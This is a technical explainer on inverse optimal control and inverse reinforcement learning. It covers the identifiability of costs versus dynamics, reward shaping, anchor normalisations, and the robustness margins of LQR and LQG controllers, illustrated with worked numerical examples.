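# Assuming known environments and costs in inverse optimal control: when it is reasonable and when it fails

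## What does inverse optimal control infer, and what does it take as given?

Inverse optimal control is a family of methods for explaining behaviour. An observer watches a system act, assumes that its actions are the best available for some purpose, and calculates that purpose. The system, called the agent, may be a flight controller, an animal, a car buyer or a robot. Control engineers posed the problem in the early 1960s. Economists and machine-learning researchers later developed closely related methods under other names, and neuroscientists now use the same mathematics to infer what an animal believes about its surroundings.

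All of these methods must combine behaviour with something fixed in advance. What they fix varies between literatures, sometimes even when the methods share a name. This section begins with the ordinary optimal control problem, which inverse optimal control reverses.

### From an environment and a cost to a policy

In optimal control, an engineer starts with an environment and a cost. The environment, or dynamics, is the rule for how a system's state changes in response to actions. The cost is a quantity to minimize. (Economists and machine-learning researchers usually speak of a reward to maximize, which is the cost with its sign changed.) The engineer uses the environment and the cost to calculate a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state.

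Take a room heater. Let x be the number of degrees by which the room is above its target, so that x is negative when the room is cold. Let u be the heating power above or below the level that would just hold the target temperature. At that resting level the room drifts back towards the target by itself; suppose a fifth of the gap closes every hour, and one extra unit of power adds one degree. Then

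x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t), with A = 0.8 and B = 1.

The cost is the sum of Q x² + R u² over all future hours, where Q is the weight on discomfort and R is the weight on moving the power away from its resting level. If both equal 1, the best policy is u = −K x with K, called the gain, equal to 0.46, so a room two degrees too cold gets 0.92 units of extra power. Raising R to 4 lowers the best gain to 0.25, and the same room gets only 0.5 units.

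This is a small case of the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR: the optimal controller for linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. In larger systems x and u are lists of numbers and A, B, Q and R are matrices. Yu and Ni (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation*, set the problem out in continuous time, up to a final time T:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

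J = x(T)ᵀ H x(T) + ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

Here J is the total cost and H is an extra price on the state in which the system ends up. The best policy is again a gain, u = −K(t) x, with K(t) = R⁻¹BᵀP(t). The matrix P(t) measures the cost still to come, and the engineer finds it by solving the Riccati equation backwards from the end:

−dP/dt = AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q, with P(T) = H.

When the final time is very far off, K settles to a constant, as it does for the heater. These formulas contain A and B as well as Q and R, so the gain depends on both the environment and the cost.

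Plenty of decisions are not linear, such as which road to take or when to scrap an engine. For these the standard framework is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the economic and the machine-learning literature, describe it with states s, actions a and three further ingredients. The reward r(s, a) is the payoff for taking action a in state s. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that s′ comes next, and plays the part that A and B play in the LQR. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) of a state, the most discounted reward an agent can expect from there on, satisfies the Bellman equation:

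V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The best action is the one that attains the maximum. Rawat and Rust compress the whole calculation into π = f(β, r, p).

### Turning the problem round

Now suppose someone who did not install the heater logs temperatures and power for a week and works out that the gain is 0.25. What determined that value?

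An observer who knows the room's dynamics and fixes Q = 1 to set the scale can solve for R, the cost weight on power. With A = 0.8 and B = 1, only R = 4 yields a gain of 0.25. Another observer might instead know that Q = 1 and R = 1 and solve for the A that the designer assumed, which is 0.47. A designer who expected more than half of any gap to close by itself each hour would use less power to correct it. Both answers fit the same log, and each depends on what the observer took as given.

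| Task | Environment | Cost | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward control | given | given | calculated |
| Cost inference | given | inferred | observed |
| Belief inference | inferred, as the agent takes it to be | given | observed |

The term "inverse optimal control" causes some confusion because it names two tasks, inferring the cost when the dynamics are given and inferring the dynamics when the cost is given. In control engineering, it has mostly had the first meaning since Rudolf Kalman's work in 1964. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in the robotics paper *Guided Cost Learning*, also use it this way, as a synonym for inverse reinforcement learning, the machine-learning term for inferring a reward from behaviour. Some neuroscientists use the terms differently. For Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*,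 inverse reinforcement learning recovers only the reward and inverse optimal control recovers only the unknown dynamics. They call recovering both inverse rational control. In an earlier paper of the same title, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) describe inverse optimal control as finding the assumed dynamics under which the observed actions are optimal for a given cost. They add that inferring the dynamics and the cost together is generally an ill-posed problem.

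Belief inference estimates the agent's internal model, which is the environment as the agent believes it to be. This differs from system identification, the long-standing engineering practice of estimating real dynamics from data. In the heater's log, the way temperature responds to power shows how the room really behaves, while the way power responds to temperature reflects what the designer thought about the room. Belief inference uses the second relationship.

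Inferring the cost helps an observer predict how an agent will behave when conditions change. Copying the policy, which machine-learning researchers call imitation learning, needs no assumption that the agent is optimising anything, but the copied policy is tied to the conditions in which the observer recorded it. If the heater is moved to a draughtier room, 0.25 is no longer the right gain, but someone who knows the cost can calculate the new one. Rawat and Rust give the example of Danish car taxes, which had been very high for so long that past data held little evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the old taxes, then computed how they would behave under different ones. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a model of travellers' route preferences for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters fitted to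 110 million trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

### What "known" can mean

A paper that describes its dynamics as known may be making any of several claims, and they are not equally strong.

The mildest assumption concerns only the form of the model. An observer may assume that the dynamics are linear and the cost quadratic, without assuming any parameter values. Yu and Ni study "unknown dynamics" in this sense. Their method estimates A and B from the data along with Q, R and H, but relies on the linear-quadratic form and on H being a known multiple of Q. Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. As Obermayer and Muckler (1965) pointed out in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, a free choice of loss function can make any controller optimal, even an unstable one.

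The observer may know the parameter values as well as the form. An engineer with a data sheet usually does, as does an experimenter who built the task. Kwon and colleagues write φ for the true parameters of the world, which the experimenter knows, and θ for the parameters of the agent's internal model, which the experimenter cannot see.

An agent that understands how a task works may still be wrong about its parameters. In the "catching fireflies" task that Kwon and colleagues simulate, an agent steers through a virtual world towards a target that has flashed briefly and vanished, and earns a reward if it stops close enough. An animal that overestimates how far each movement carries it could plan perfectly from that estimate and still stop short every time. Kwon and colleagues call such behaviour "rational but not optimal". Daptardar and colleagues assume that their agents understand the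 task's structure correctly but not its parameters.

Finally, the observer and the agent may share one model, which is what cost inference requires. Suppose the heater's designer worked with A = 0.8, but the room is draughtier and the true value is 0.6. An observer who also uses 0.8 will correctly recover R = 4, because the designer used that value of A to compute the gain. A more careful observer who measures the room and uses 0.6 will wrongly conclude that R is about 1.8, despite having a more accurate model of the room.

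Economists usually remove this difficulty by assuming rational expectations, which means that the agent's internal model equals the real environment. In a Markov decision process, the agent's beliefs about the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) are then correct, although it may not know which state will come next. This assumption is useful because nobody can observe a person's beliefs directly, but an observer with enough data can count how often each state follows each action. Under rational expectations, the resulting estimate also describes what the person believed. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption, meaning that it goes much of the way toward narrowing many possible explanations down to one. Economists who make it treat p as known and infer the reward.

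Sometimes the reward is obvious, and researchers don't need to assume rational expectations. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which Anderson and colleagues could reasonably assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Given this reward and some restrictions on the form of p, they could infer from the direction of the serves how the players believed each choice would affect their chances of winning.

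### How the assumption passed from field to field

Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba posed the general question at the RAND Corporation in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*. They took an optimal policy and the equations that constrain the problem as given, and asked which criterion leads to that policy.

Kalman's 1964 paper turned the question into a theory. According to Obermayer and Muckler, engineers had computer programs that would produce the optimal controller for any quadratic cost, but they had no principled way to choose the cost, so they tried one after another until the result looked good. Kalman started from the controller instead and found a test for whether a given control law is optimal for at least one quadratic cost. The test applies under strict conditions: the plant (the system under control) is linear with constant coefficients, the control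 law is linear and constant, all state variables are directly measurable, and there is a single control input.

Researchers began applying inverse optimal control to people almost immediately. Obermayer and Muckler took published mathematical models of human operators, treated them as control laws, and calculated which costs those laws would minimise. Their data were inconclusive, though some trends were consistent with the idea that operators optimise. They kept Kalman's assumptions, which they acknowledged excluded many interesting problems.

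By the 1990s computers could do much of the calculation. Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, included the inverse problem among the applications of linear matrix inequalities. A linear matrix inequality requires a matrix that depends linearly on some unknowns to have no negative eigenvalues, and efficient algorithms can find unknowns that satisfy it. The optimality conditions for the inverse LQR contain products such as PB and RK. If the observer knows A, B and K, every such product is linear in the unknowns P, Q and R, so these algorithms apply. If A and B are unknown too, products such as PB contain two unknowns, and the conditions are no longer linear. Yu and Ni observe that later extensions, to noisy systems, partly observed ones and several agents, kept the premise that the observer knows the system matrices or can identify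 them separately.

Economists came to the problem separately. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, modelled how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace each engine. Rust's method solves the Bellman equation for a trial set of parameters in an inner loop, and adjusts the parameters in an outer loop to maximise the probability of Zurcher's actual decisions.

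Real decisions are never perfectly regular, and a strictly optimal policy would rule some of them out. So Rust added a term for considerations that the agent can see and the observer cannot. If these follow the extreme value distribution, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(value of the action / σ), where σ sets how much the hidden considerations matter. Machine-learning researchers explain the apparent randomness differently, but Rawat and Rust show that they later reached the same formula by giving the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably.

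The machine-learning branch begins with Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal in a Markov decision process, and gave three algorithms for choosing among them. They wanted to use inverse reinforcement learning to teach machines skilled behaviour by example and to discover what reward a natural system is optimising.

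Most early algorithms had to solve the forward problem again for every candidate reward, which requires what Finn and colleagues call "perfect knowledge of the system dynamics". Nobody has that knowledge for a robot arm handling unfamiliar objects. A group of methods from 2011 onwards, including Finn and colleagues' guided cost learning, does not need it. These methods assume that a demonstrator produces a whole trajectory τ with probability exp(−c(τ)) / Z, where c(τ) is the trajectory's cost, so lower-cost trajectories are more likely. Z is the sum of exp(−c) over every trajectory the demonstrator might have produced. Earlier methods needed a model of the dynamics to compute Z exactly. The newer ones estimate it from sample runs, weighting each run to correct for how likely it was to be sampled. In guided cost learning, the robot generates the runs itself and improves its policy as it goes,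 so that later runs fall where the current cost estimate is low.

The observer no longer has to write the dynamics down, but the method still assumes that the demonstrator knew them, and this assumption is now harder to notice. The method compares the demonstrations with sample runs from the real environment, as if the demonstrator had been choosing among the same possibilities. If a person was wrong about how the arm moves, that comparison would be invalid, just as the heater's designer, with the wrong figure for the room, misleads an observer who has measured it.

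## Why can the environment and the cost not both be left open?

An observer who knows neither the environment nor the cost can offset a change in one with a change in the other and still fit the same log. A few lines of algebra show exactly how this works in a control problem with a single state.

### One gain, many explanations

Take a system with one state x and one input u, in continuous time:

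dx/dt = ax + bu

The target is x = 0. Without control, the state returns to the target if a is negative and moves away from it if a is positive. The positive number b is the strength of the input. A designer chooses u to minimise the integral of qx² + ru² over all future time, where q is the weight on error and r is the weight on effort. An observer sees the resulting policy, u = −kx.

With one state, the matrices in the Riccati equation are ordinary numbers, and with an unlimited future P is constant. The equation becomes

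2aP − b²P²/r + q = 0.

The gain is k = bP/r, so P = rk/b. Substituting this and dividing by r gives

q/r = k² − 2ak/b.

The observer can read k off the log. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, the cost ratio q/r and the environment ratio a/b. For b = 1 and an observed gain of 2, these are some of the solutions:

| a | Without control, the state | q/r |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | returns to the target | 6 |
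| 0 | stays where it is | 4 |
| 0.5 | runs away | 2 |
| 1 | runs away twice as fast | 0 |

A designer who chooses a gain of 2 must put a large weight on error if they expect the system to correct itself, but only a third of that weight if they expect errors to grow at rate 0.5. At a = 1, the formula gives error zero weight, and a gain of 2 uses the least control effort that will keep the state from growing without bound.

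Collecting more data of the same kind does not help, because every entry satisfies u = −2x. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) proves a general version of this for controllers that replan at every step and carry out only the first action of each plan. Once the log covers enough different states, further observations add no information about the cost, even if the observer knows A and B.

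### Gains that no cost explains

If a is above 1, the formula gives a negative q/r. At a = 1.5 it is −2, which would mean the designer wanted the state to be far from its target. Yet the controller still works, because with a gain of 2 the state shrinks at rate kb − a = 0.5.

Kalman's 1964 test catches cases like this one. As *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) recounts, he found that some feedback laws stabilise a linear system without being optimal for any meaningful cost, meaning a quadratic price on the state plus a quadratic price on the control. The test concerns a property of the feedback loop called the return difference, which must have a magnitude of at least 1 at every frequency. For the one-state system the frequency drops out, and the test reduces to

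(kb − a)² ≥ a².

The left side minus the right side equals b²(k² − 2ak/b), so Kalman's condition holds exactly when the formula gives a non-negative q/r. Physically, the condition means that under an optimal controller, the state must approach the target at least as fast as it would move if left alone. At a = 1.5, the uncontrolled state grows at rate 1.5 and the controlled state shrinks at only 0.5, so the controller does not meet the condition.

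The condition therefore tests whether a gain and an environment are compatible. If the gain is 2, the designer cannot have believed that a was above 1, but could have believed it had any lower value.

Even this limited conclusion depends on the form of the cost. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) proves, for discrete-time systems, that any stabilising gain is optimal for some positive-definite quadratic cost if the cost may contain products of state and action. Here, with a = 1.5, a gain of 2 minimises the cost 2.5x² + 3xu + u², which is positive whenever x or u is not zero. An observer who allows such terms therefore cannot rule out any environment in which the controller is stable.

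### Whose value of a?

It may seem that the observer could just measure a. If b = 1 and k = 2, and the state shrinks at rate 1.5, then a must be 0.5. (The observer needs to know b for this, or to see some variation in u that the policy did not cause. When u is always exactly −2x, the log reveals only the combination a − 2b.)

But the gain, like the heater's, reflects the value of a that the designer believed in. A designer who thought that a was 0 and weighted error four times as heavily as effort would also choose a gain of 2. An observer who puts the measured 0.5 into the formula then gets a cost ratio of 2 instead of the true 4. The observer could justify using the measured value only by assuming rational expectations.

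*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, applies the point more widely. An observer can infer payoffs from choices only relative to the dynamics, the options available, the agent's information and the assumed source of randomness. If the observer's model omits a relevant state, the inferred reward can include effects that are really due to the agent's beliefs or constraints. For example, a driver who avoids a bridge because they wrongly think it is closed would appear to dislike bridges.

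### Counting the unknowns

For decisions that are not linear, the observer can see the problem by counting. Take a Markov decision process with 10 states and 3 actions. A policy assigns three probabilities in each state, and they must sum to 1, so it has 10 × 2 = 20 free numbers. An explanation of the policy needs one discount factor and 10 × 3 = 30 rewards. It also needs ten transition probabilities for each of the 30 pairs of state and action. Nine of each ten are free, which makes 270. The total is 301. (Rawat and Rust, who make the argument in general terms, count rewards and transitions a little differently, and their formula gives 321.)

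With such a large surplus, many explanations fit, but the equations might still rule out some environments, as Kalman's condition does. A simple construction settles whether they do.

It uses the choice model from the previous section, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(value of the action / σ). Machine-learning researchers call this rule softmax. In this model the value of a state is a smoothed version of the maximum in the Bellman equation:

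V(s) = σ log Σ exp(value of action a in s / σ),

with the sum running over the available actions. (From here on, a is an action again.) Set σ = 1, and let the observer propose the reward

r̂(s, a) = log π(a | s),

the logarithm of the observed probability of each action. Suppose for a moment that every future state is worth nothing. The value of an action is then just log π(a | s). Its exponential is π(a | s), these add up to 1 over the actions, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. So the present state is worth nothing either, which is consistent with the supposition. The predicted probability of each action is then exactly π(a | s), the observed one.

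The argument does not use the transition probabilities or the discount factor, so the log-policy reward makes the observed behaviour optimal in every environment. An observer who leaves the reward unrestricted therefore cannot learn anything about the environment from the policy.

Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator, and an example shows why it explains nothing. Every day a walker comes to the same fork, where the left path leads to a café and the right path to a car park. The walk ends at either. The walker gets a reward of 2 for arriving at the café and 0 for everything else. With β = 0.5, going left is worth 1 and going right 0, so the walker goes left with probability e/(e + 1), or 73 per cent. The log-policy reward for this behaviour is −0.31 for turning left, −1.31 for turning right and 0 for arriving anywhere. This reward reproduces the 73 per cent exactly but gives no value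 to reaching the café. If the café moved to the end of the right path, the log-policy reward would still predict a left turn 73 per cent of the time.

### What stays open when the environment is known

Even if the observer accepts rational expectations, estimates the 270 transition probabilities from data and takes the discount factor from another source, 30 rewards are still unknown and the policy contains only 20 numbers. Different rewards can therefore produce the same policy. Bellman and Kalaba seem to have expected this, since the abstract of *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* refers to the "criterion function or functions" that lead to a policy.

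The ten missing numbers, one for each state, correspond to a transformation called potential-based reward shaping. Choose any number h(s) for each state, and replace the reward with

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s).

Compared with r, the reward r_h subtracts h(s) when the agent acts in state s and adds βh(s′) when it arrives in s′. The next step's reward subtracts h(s′), which discounting reduces to βh(s′), so the two terms cancel. Over a whole run, only the h term for the initial state remains, and no action can change it. The best policy is therefore the same for r and r_h.

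In the walker's case, let h be 2 at the café and 0 everywhere else. The reward for arriving at the café falls from 2 to 0, and the reward for turning left rises from 0 to 0.5 × 2 = 1. With these new rewards, the walker likes turning left rather than coffee, but behaves the same way.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves this invariance and credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with showing that, in this model, shaping is essentially the only ambiguity once the environment and the discount factor are fixed. The log-policy reward is the true reward shaped with h equal to the value function V. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that the data do not constrain the reward where the agent never goes.

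Linear controllers have the same ambiguity. Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, assume that the observer knows A and B, and fix R as well, yet find that the state cost is in general not identifiable. Their example amounts to a cart with speed v and position y, in which the input changes the speed and the speed changes the position:

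v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t), y(t+1) = y(t) + v(t).

Zhang and Ringh show that adding α(v² + 2vy), for a small positive α, to the cost y² + u² leaves the optimal gain unchanged. The expression v² + 2vy equals y(t+1)² − y(t)², the change in squared position over one step, so its sum over a run depends only on where the cart starts and finishes. One observer could therefore report a cost that penalizes position but not speed, another could report one that also penalizes speed, and both would predict every action correctly.

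Counting parameters gives the same result. Jin and colleagues point out that a linear policy with n states and m inputs contains mn numbers, so an observer cannot recover more than mn cost parameters from it. The cart's policy has two numbers, which are too few to determine the three in its state-cost matrix. The odd cost in the earlier example, 2.5x² + 3xu + u², also comes from shaping. It equals −2x² + u², the cost that rewards error, plus 1.5 times the rate of change of x².

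Finally, behaviour alone does not reveal the scale of the cost. Multiplying every weight in a quadratic cost by the same positive number does not change the best controller. In a softmax model, doubling both the rewards and the noise level σ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The walker who chooses the café 73 per cent of the time may like coffee a little and choose fairly consistently, or like it a lot and choose erratically. An observer therefore cannot compare the strength of two people's preferences without assuming something about how noisy each person's choices are.

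### Normalisations, and what happens when they are wrong

Researchers deal with these ambiguities by fixing some numbers in advance, which they call normalising. Some normalisations only choose a unit of measurement, but others are assumptions about the agent that can be false.

Jin and colleagues remove the scale of a quadratic cost by requiring the diagonal entries of R to sum to 1, which only chooses a unit. According to Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, most studies go further and set R equal to the identity matrix. With a single input, the two conventions coincide. With several inputs, using the identity matrix also assumes that the cost weights every input equally and has no cross terms between inputs, which is a strong assumption about a person's muscles. Cao and colleagues develop methods for recovering R because it is unknown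 in various applications. The gain K sometimes shows that the chosen R is wrong, because if the matrix product RKB is not symmetric, no state cost can make that R fit the gain.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes that even adding a constant to every reward is safe only when the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. If a traveller can choose between short and long routes, an extra unit of reward per step makes the long ones more attractive.

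To remove the shaping ambiguity, economists usually choose an "anchor action" in each state and declare its reward known, often zero. In the example with 10 states and 3 actions this supplies the ten missing numbers. Kang describes the calculation that follows:

1. The observer compares the logarithms of the choice probabilities in each state, which gives the differences between action values there.
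2. The known reward of the anchor action turns the Bellman equation into a linear equation for V, which has exactly one solution.
3. The observer subtracts the discounted value of the future from each action value. What remains is the reward.

The last two steps use the transition probabilities, so a mistaken belief about the environment would pass straight into the reward.

Kang calls the anchor action "a normalization, not a restriction", because it does not limit the behaviour that the model can represent. That description is fair if the observer only wants to describe behaviour in the present environment. But *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), which also relies on a normalisation of this kind, gives prediction under changed dynamics or options as a reason for learning a reward. Rawat and Rust call the anchor "far from innocuous",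 and for this purpose they are right, since a wrong anchor can make these predictions wrong without affecting the fit.

The walker shows how. Suppose an observer takes the reward for arriving at either destination to be zero. This is wrong for the café. The observer concludes that turning left is worth 1 more than turning right, and fits the data perfectly. Then the café moves to the right-hand path. The walker now turns right 73 per cent of the time, while the observer predicts 73 per cent to the left. No quantity of data from the old layout could have revealed the error. The shaping formula contains the transition probabilities p, so two rewards that are equivalent under one set of transitions generally stop being equivalent under another. (For the same reason, watching an agent in a second environment can help to separate them.)

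Some predictions stay correct even when the anchor is wrong. If the council puts a toll worth 1 on the left path and leaves the café where it was, the true reward and the mistaken one both imply that the walker will choose each path half the time. Adding a known amount to both rewards leaves them equivalent as long as the environment stays the same. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues and by van der Laan and colleagues identifying other predictions that hold even when the reward remains uncertain.

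When conclusions depend on an anchor, the observer needs a reason to believe it. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serialised fiction, in which the anchor is the option to stop. A reader who quits gets nothing more from the story, so zero is a natural value for stopping. Setting it to zero is still an assumption, because it treats whatever the reader does instead as equally attractive at every point in the story.

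Machine-learning researchers have tried a different restriction in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. This method trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from that of a trained policy, and the classifier's score has one part meant to represent the reward and another meant to represent shaping. Making the reward part depend only on the state rules out a liking for left turns, and the observer of the walker would then correctly infer that the café is worth 2 more than the car park. The method would fail if the walker preferred the left path for its scenery.

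Kang shows that, with deterministic transitions, a perfectly trained classifier recovers only log π(a | s), which is again the trivial reward. The true reward can be separated out only if it depends on the state alone, transitions are deterministic, the transitions connect the states suitably and the data cover them, and training reaches its exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

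Even so, separating the reward from the dynamics more cleanly can help in practice. Rawat and Rust report an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. An ant trained with an earlier adversarial method, whose learned reward encoded the original dynamics, failed completely. The ant learned to crawl when trained with the reward from the newer method.

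## Why is the assumption reasonable for engineered systems?

The ambiguities in the previous section arise when an observer has only a log of behaviour. An engineered controller usually also comes with a wiring diagram, a model and test reports, and often with the cost itself. An observer who has these documents can look up the value of a that the designer used. Otherwise, the observer can measure the system, and has good reason to expect that the designer did too and got roughly the same result.

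### What the designer settles in advance

The designer of a controller chooses its inputs and outputs, and the wiring diagram lists every signal that can affect its actions. The heater's controller receives one temperature and sets one power level. It cannot respond to a weather forecast because it doesn't receive one. With people, the observer's model often omits something that affects their actions, such as a driver's reason for avoiding a bridge.

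Designers often shape the surroundings as well. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes factories where engineers plan the welding robot and its workspace together. They design the production line so that nothing unexpected happens, and human supervisors step in if something does. If engineers cannot predict where people will walk, they can put up a fence to keep them out of the workspace.

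Physics usually supplies the form of an engineered system's dynamics. For example, a satellite's rotation depends on its moment of inertia and the torque on it, and an engineer can write down the equation for this motion before anyone builds the satellite. Bernhardsson and Åström, in their lecture slides *Control System Design*, note that good models were often available in the space programme and in aircraft design, where engineers took up optimal control early.

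The numbers in the equations come from system identification. The heater needs only two experiments. Leave the power at its resting level in a room that is 2 degrees too warm, and an hour later the room is 1.6 degrees too warm, so A = 0.8. Then cut the power by one unit. The room ends the next hour 0.28 degrees too warm instead of the 1.28 that drift alone would have produced, so B = 1. Real readings contain noise, so engineers take many of them and choose the A and B that minimise the sum of

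(x(t+1) − A x(t) − B u(t))².

Engineers cannot separate A from B using a log in which the heater always follows its policy, so they also inject test signals that the policy would not have produced. They can do this because they control the machine's inputs.

The cost is on file too, because the software that calculates an LQR gain needs Q and R before it can start. The resulting gain minimises exactly the cost that the designer typed in, at least on the designer's model. (Training an AI system on a written reward gives no such guarantee about what the system ends up pursuing.)

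### How much a wrong model costs

No measured value is exact, so the practical question is how badly a controller performs when its designer's model is slightly wrong. Take the one-state system from the previous section, dx/dt = ax + bu, with a = 0.5, b = 1, q = 2 and r = 1. If the state starts at x = 1 and the controller uses a gain k, the state shrinks at rate k − 0.5 and the total cost is

J(k) = (2 + k²) / (2k − 1).

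The lowest possible cost is 2, at k = 2. A designer who has the wrong value of a will choose a different gain, k = a + √(a² + 2), and then run it on the real system:

| Designer's value of a | Gain | Actual cost | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.73 | 2.12 | 6.0% |
| 0.5 (correct) | 2.00 | 2.00 | none |
| 0.4 | 1.87 | 2.01 | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | 2.03 | 1.3% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 2.19 | 9.4% |
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 50% |
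| −1.75 | 0.50 | unlimited | – |

A designer who uses 0.3 instead of 0.5 has underestimated a by 40 per cent and pays 1.3 per cent more. The reason is that the cost curve is flat at its lowest point. Its derivative is zero there, so a small change in the gain has no first-order effect on the cost, and what remains is proportional to the square of the change. In this example the extra cost is exactly

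J(k) − 2 = (k − 2)² / (2k − 1).

Halving the error in a from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore cuts the extra cost to about a quarter, from 1.3 to 0.3 per cent.

This tolerance ends at k = 0.5, where the denominator reaches zero. At that gain, the control only just cancels the state's tendency to move away from its target, so the state never returns. A designer who believed that a was −1.75 would choose this gain. Overestimating a is safer here, because a gain that is too high wastes effort but keeps the system stable.

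These percentages measure how well the controller performs. The same error would also distort a cost inferred from the controller, but the size of that distortion has to be calculated separately, and the result is less reassuring.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) prove in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that the pattern holds for linear systems of any size. Certainty equivalence means fitting a model to data and then designing the controller as if the model were exact. They assume the designer knows Q and R but has to estimate A and B. If neither estimate is off by more than ε, the extra cost is at most a constant times ε², for small enough ε. Estimation error typically falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, so the extra cost falls in proportion to 1/N.

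The alternative is robust control, in which the designer allows for every model within the margin of error. Mania and colleagues compare their result with a robust method by Dean and colleagues, whose bound on the extra cost is proportional to ε instead of ε². Treating the estimate as the truth is therefore better when the model is accurate. The robust method is safer when the model is moderately inaccurate, because its guarantee holds at values of ε where the certainty-equivalent controller may be unstable. Dean and colleagues had already seen both effects in experiments.

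How small ε must be depends on the system. The constant in the theorem grows when even the best controller leaves the system close to instability, when the inputs have little influence over part of the state, and when some cost weights are much larger than others. An engineer can estimate all of these from the model.

### Stability margins

Engineers also measure directly how wrong a model can be before the controller fails. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) quotes the American military specification for flight control systems, which requires a margin for such error. The reasons it lists include errors in the mathematical model, manufacturing tolerances, wear, changes in the power supply, and mistakes by maintenance crews during calibration. The margin therefore allows for a model that is inexact at delivery or becomes so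 later.

The two standard measures are the gain margin and the phase margin. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the strength of the control can differ from the model before the system becomes unstable. The phase margin is the corresponding limit on delay, measured in degrees, where 360 degrees is a full cycle.

An LQR has guaranteed margins whatever the plant. It stays stable if its actuators deliver anything from half their expected strength upwards, or if they lag by less than 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle. For a one-state system the first guarantee follows from Kalman's condition in the previous section:

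kb − a ≥ a, and therefore kb ≥ 2a.

If the actuator delivers only a fraction m of its expected strength, the system remains stable as long as mkb is greater than a, which any m above one half ensures. Individual systems often tolerate more than is guaranteed. The example above, with a = 0.5 and k = 2, remains stable with any actuator stronger than a quarter of its expected strength, or with a delay of up to 0.68 time units.

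The guarantee requires that the controller measure every state and that the matrix R be diagonal, so the cost contains no products of different inputs. Lehtomaki and colleagues give an example with a non-diagonal R in which the gain margin can be arbitrarily small.

They also object that the military specification tested systems with several control loops by varying one loop at a time and holding the others at their nominal values. In an aircraft, changes in speed and altitude alter the effectiveness of all the control surfaces at once. One of their examples has two inputs, and each loop tolerates any increase in gain when varied alone. But with the strongest coupling they consider, the system becomes unstable if slightly more than 8 per cent of one input leaks into the other with the wrong sign. An LQR that returns the same plant to its target at the same rate does not have this weakness.

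The LQR's own guarantee can also fall short in practice. It does not cover an actuator that fails completely, because that takes m below one half. Lehtomaki and colleagues trace much of their work to a study of the Trident submarine's automatic depth-keeping controller, in which the system became unstable when one of two actuators reached its limit.

### When the sensors do not measure everything

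Most real controllers cannot measure every state. The usual solution is linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which combines an LQR with a Kalman filter. The filter contains a copy of the plant model, which it uses to predict the sensor readings. It then corrects its state estimate based on the difference between the predicted and actual readings, and the LQR acts on that estimate.

In 1978 John Doyle proved that this combination has no guaranteed margins at all. His counterexample has two states and one sensor, which measures only the first state:

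dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂, dx₂/dt = x₂ + u.

The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², and random disturbances of intensity σ push both states equally. If q and σ are both 1, the system becomes unstable when the actuator is 6 per cent stronger than the model assumes. If both are 60, a 1 per cent error is enough, and the margin shrinks towards zero as they increase further. With sensors on both states and q = 1, an LQR would keep the same plant stable with any actuator above 47 per cent of its expected strength.

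The difference comes from the filter's copy of the model. This copy stays the same when the real actuator changes, so the filter wrongly predicts the effects of the controller's actions. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that a controller with a filter would keep the LQR's margins if the filter's model changed along with the plant.

Doyle's result is compatible with the theorem of Mania and colleagues, which also covers LQG. The theorem guarantees a small loss only when the model error is small enough, which in Doyle's example can mean less than 1 per cent. An LQG designer therefore has to check the margins of each design.

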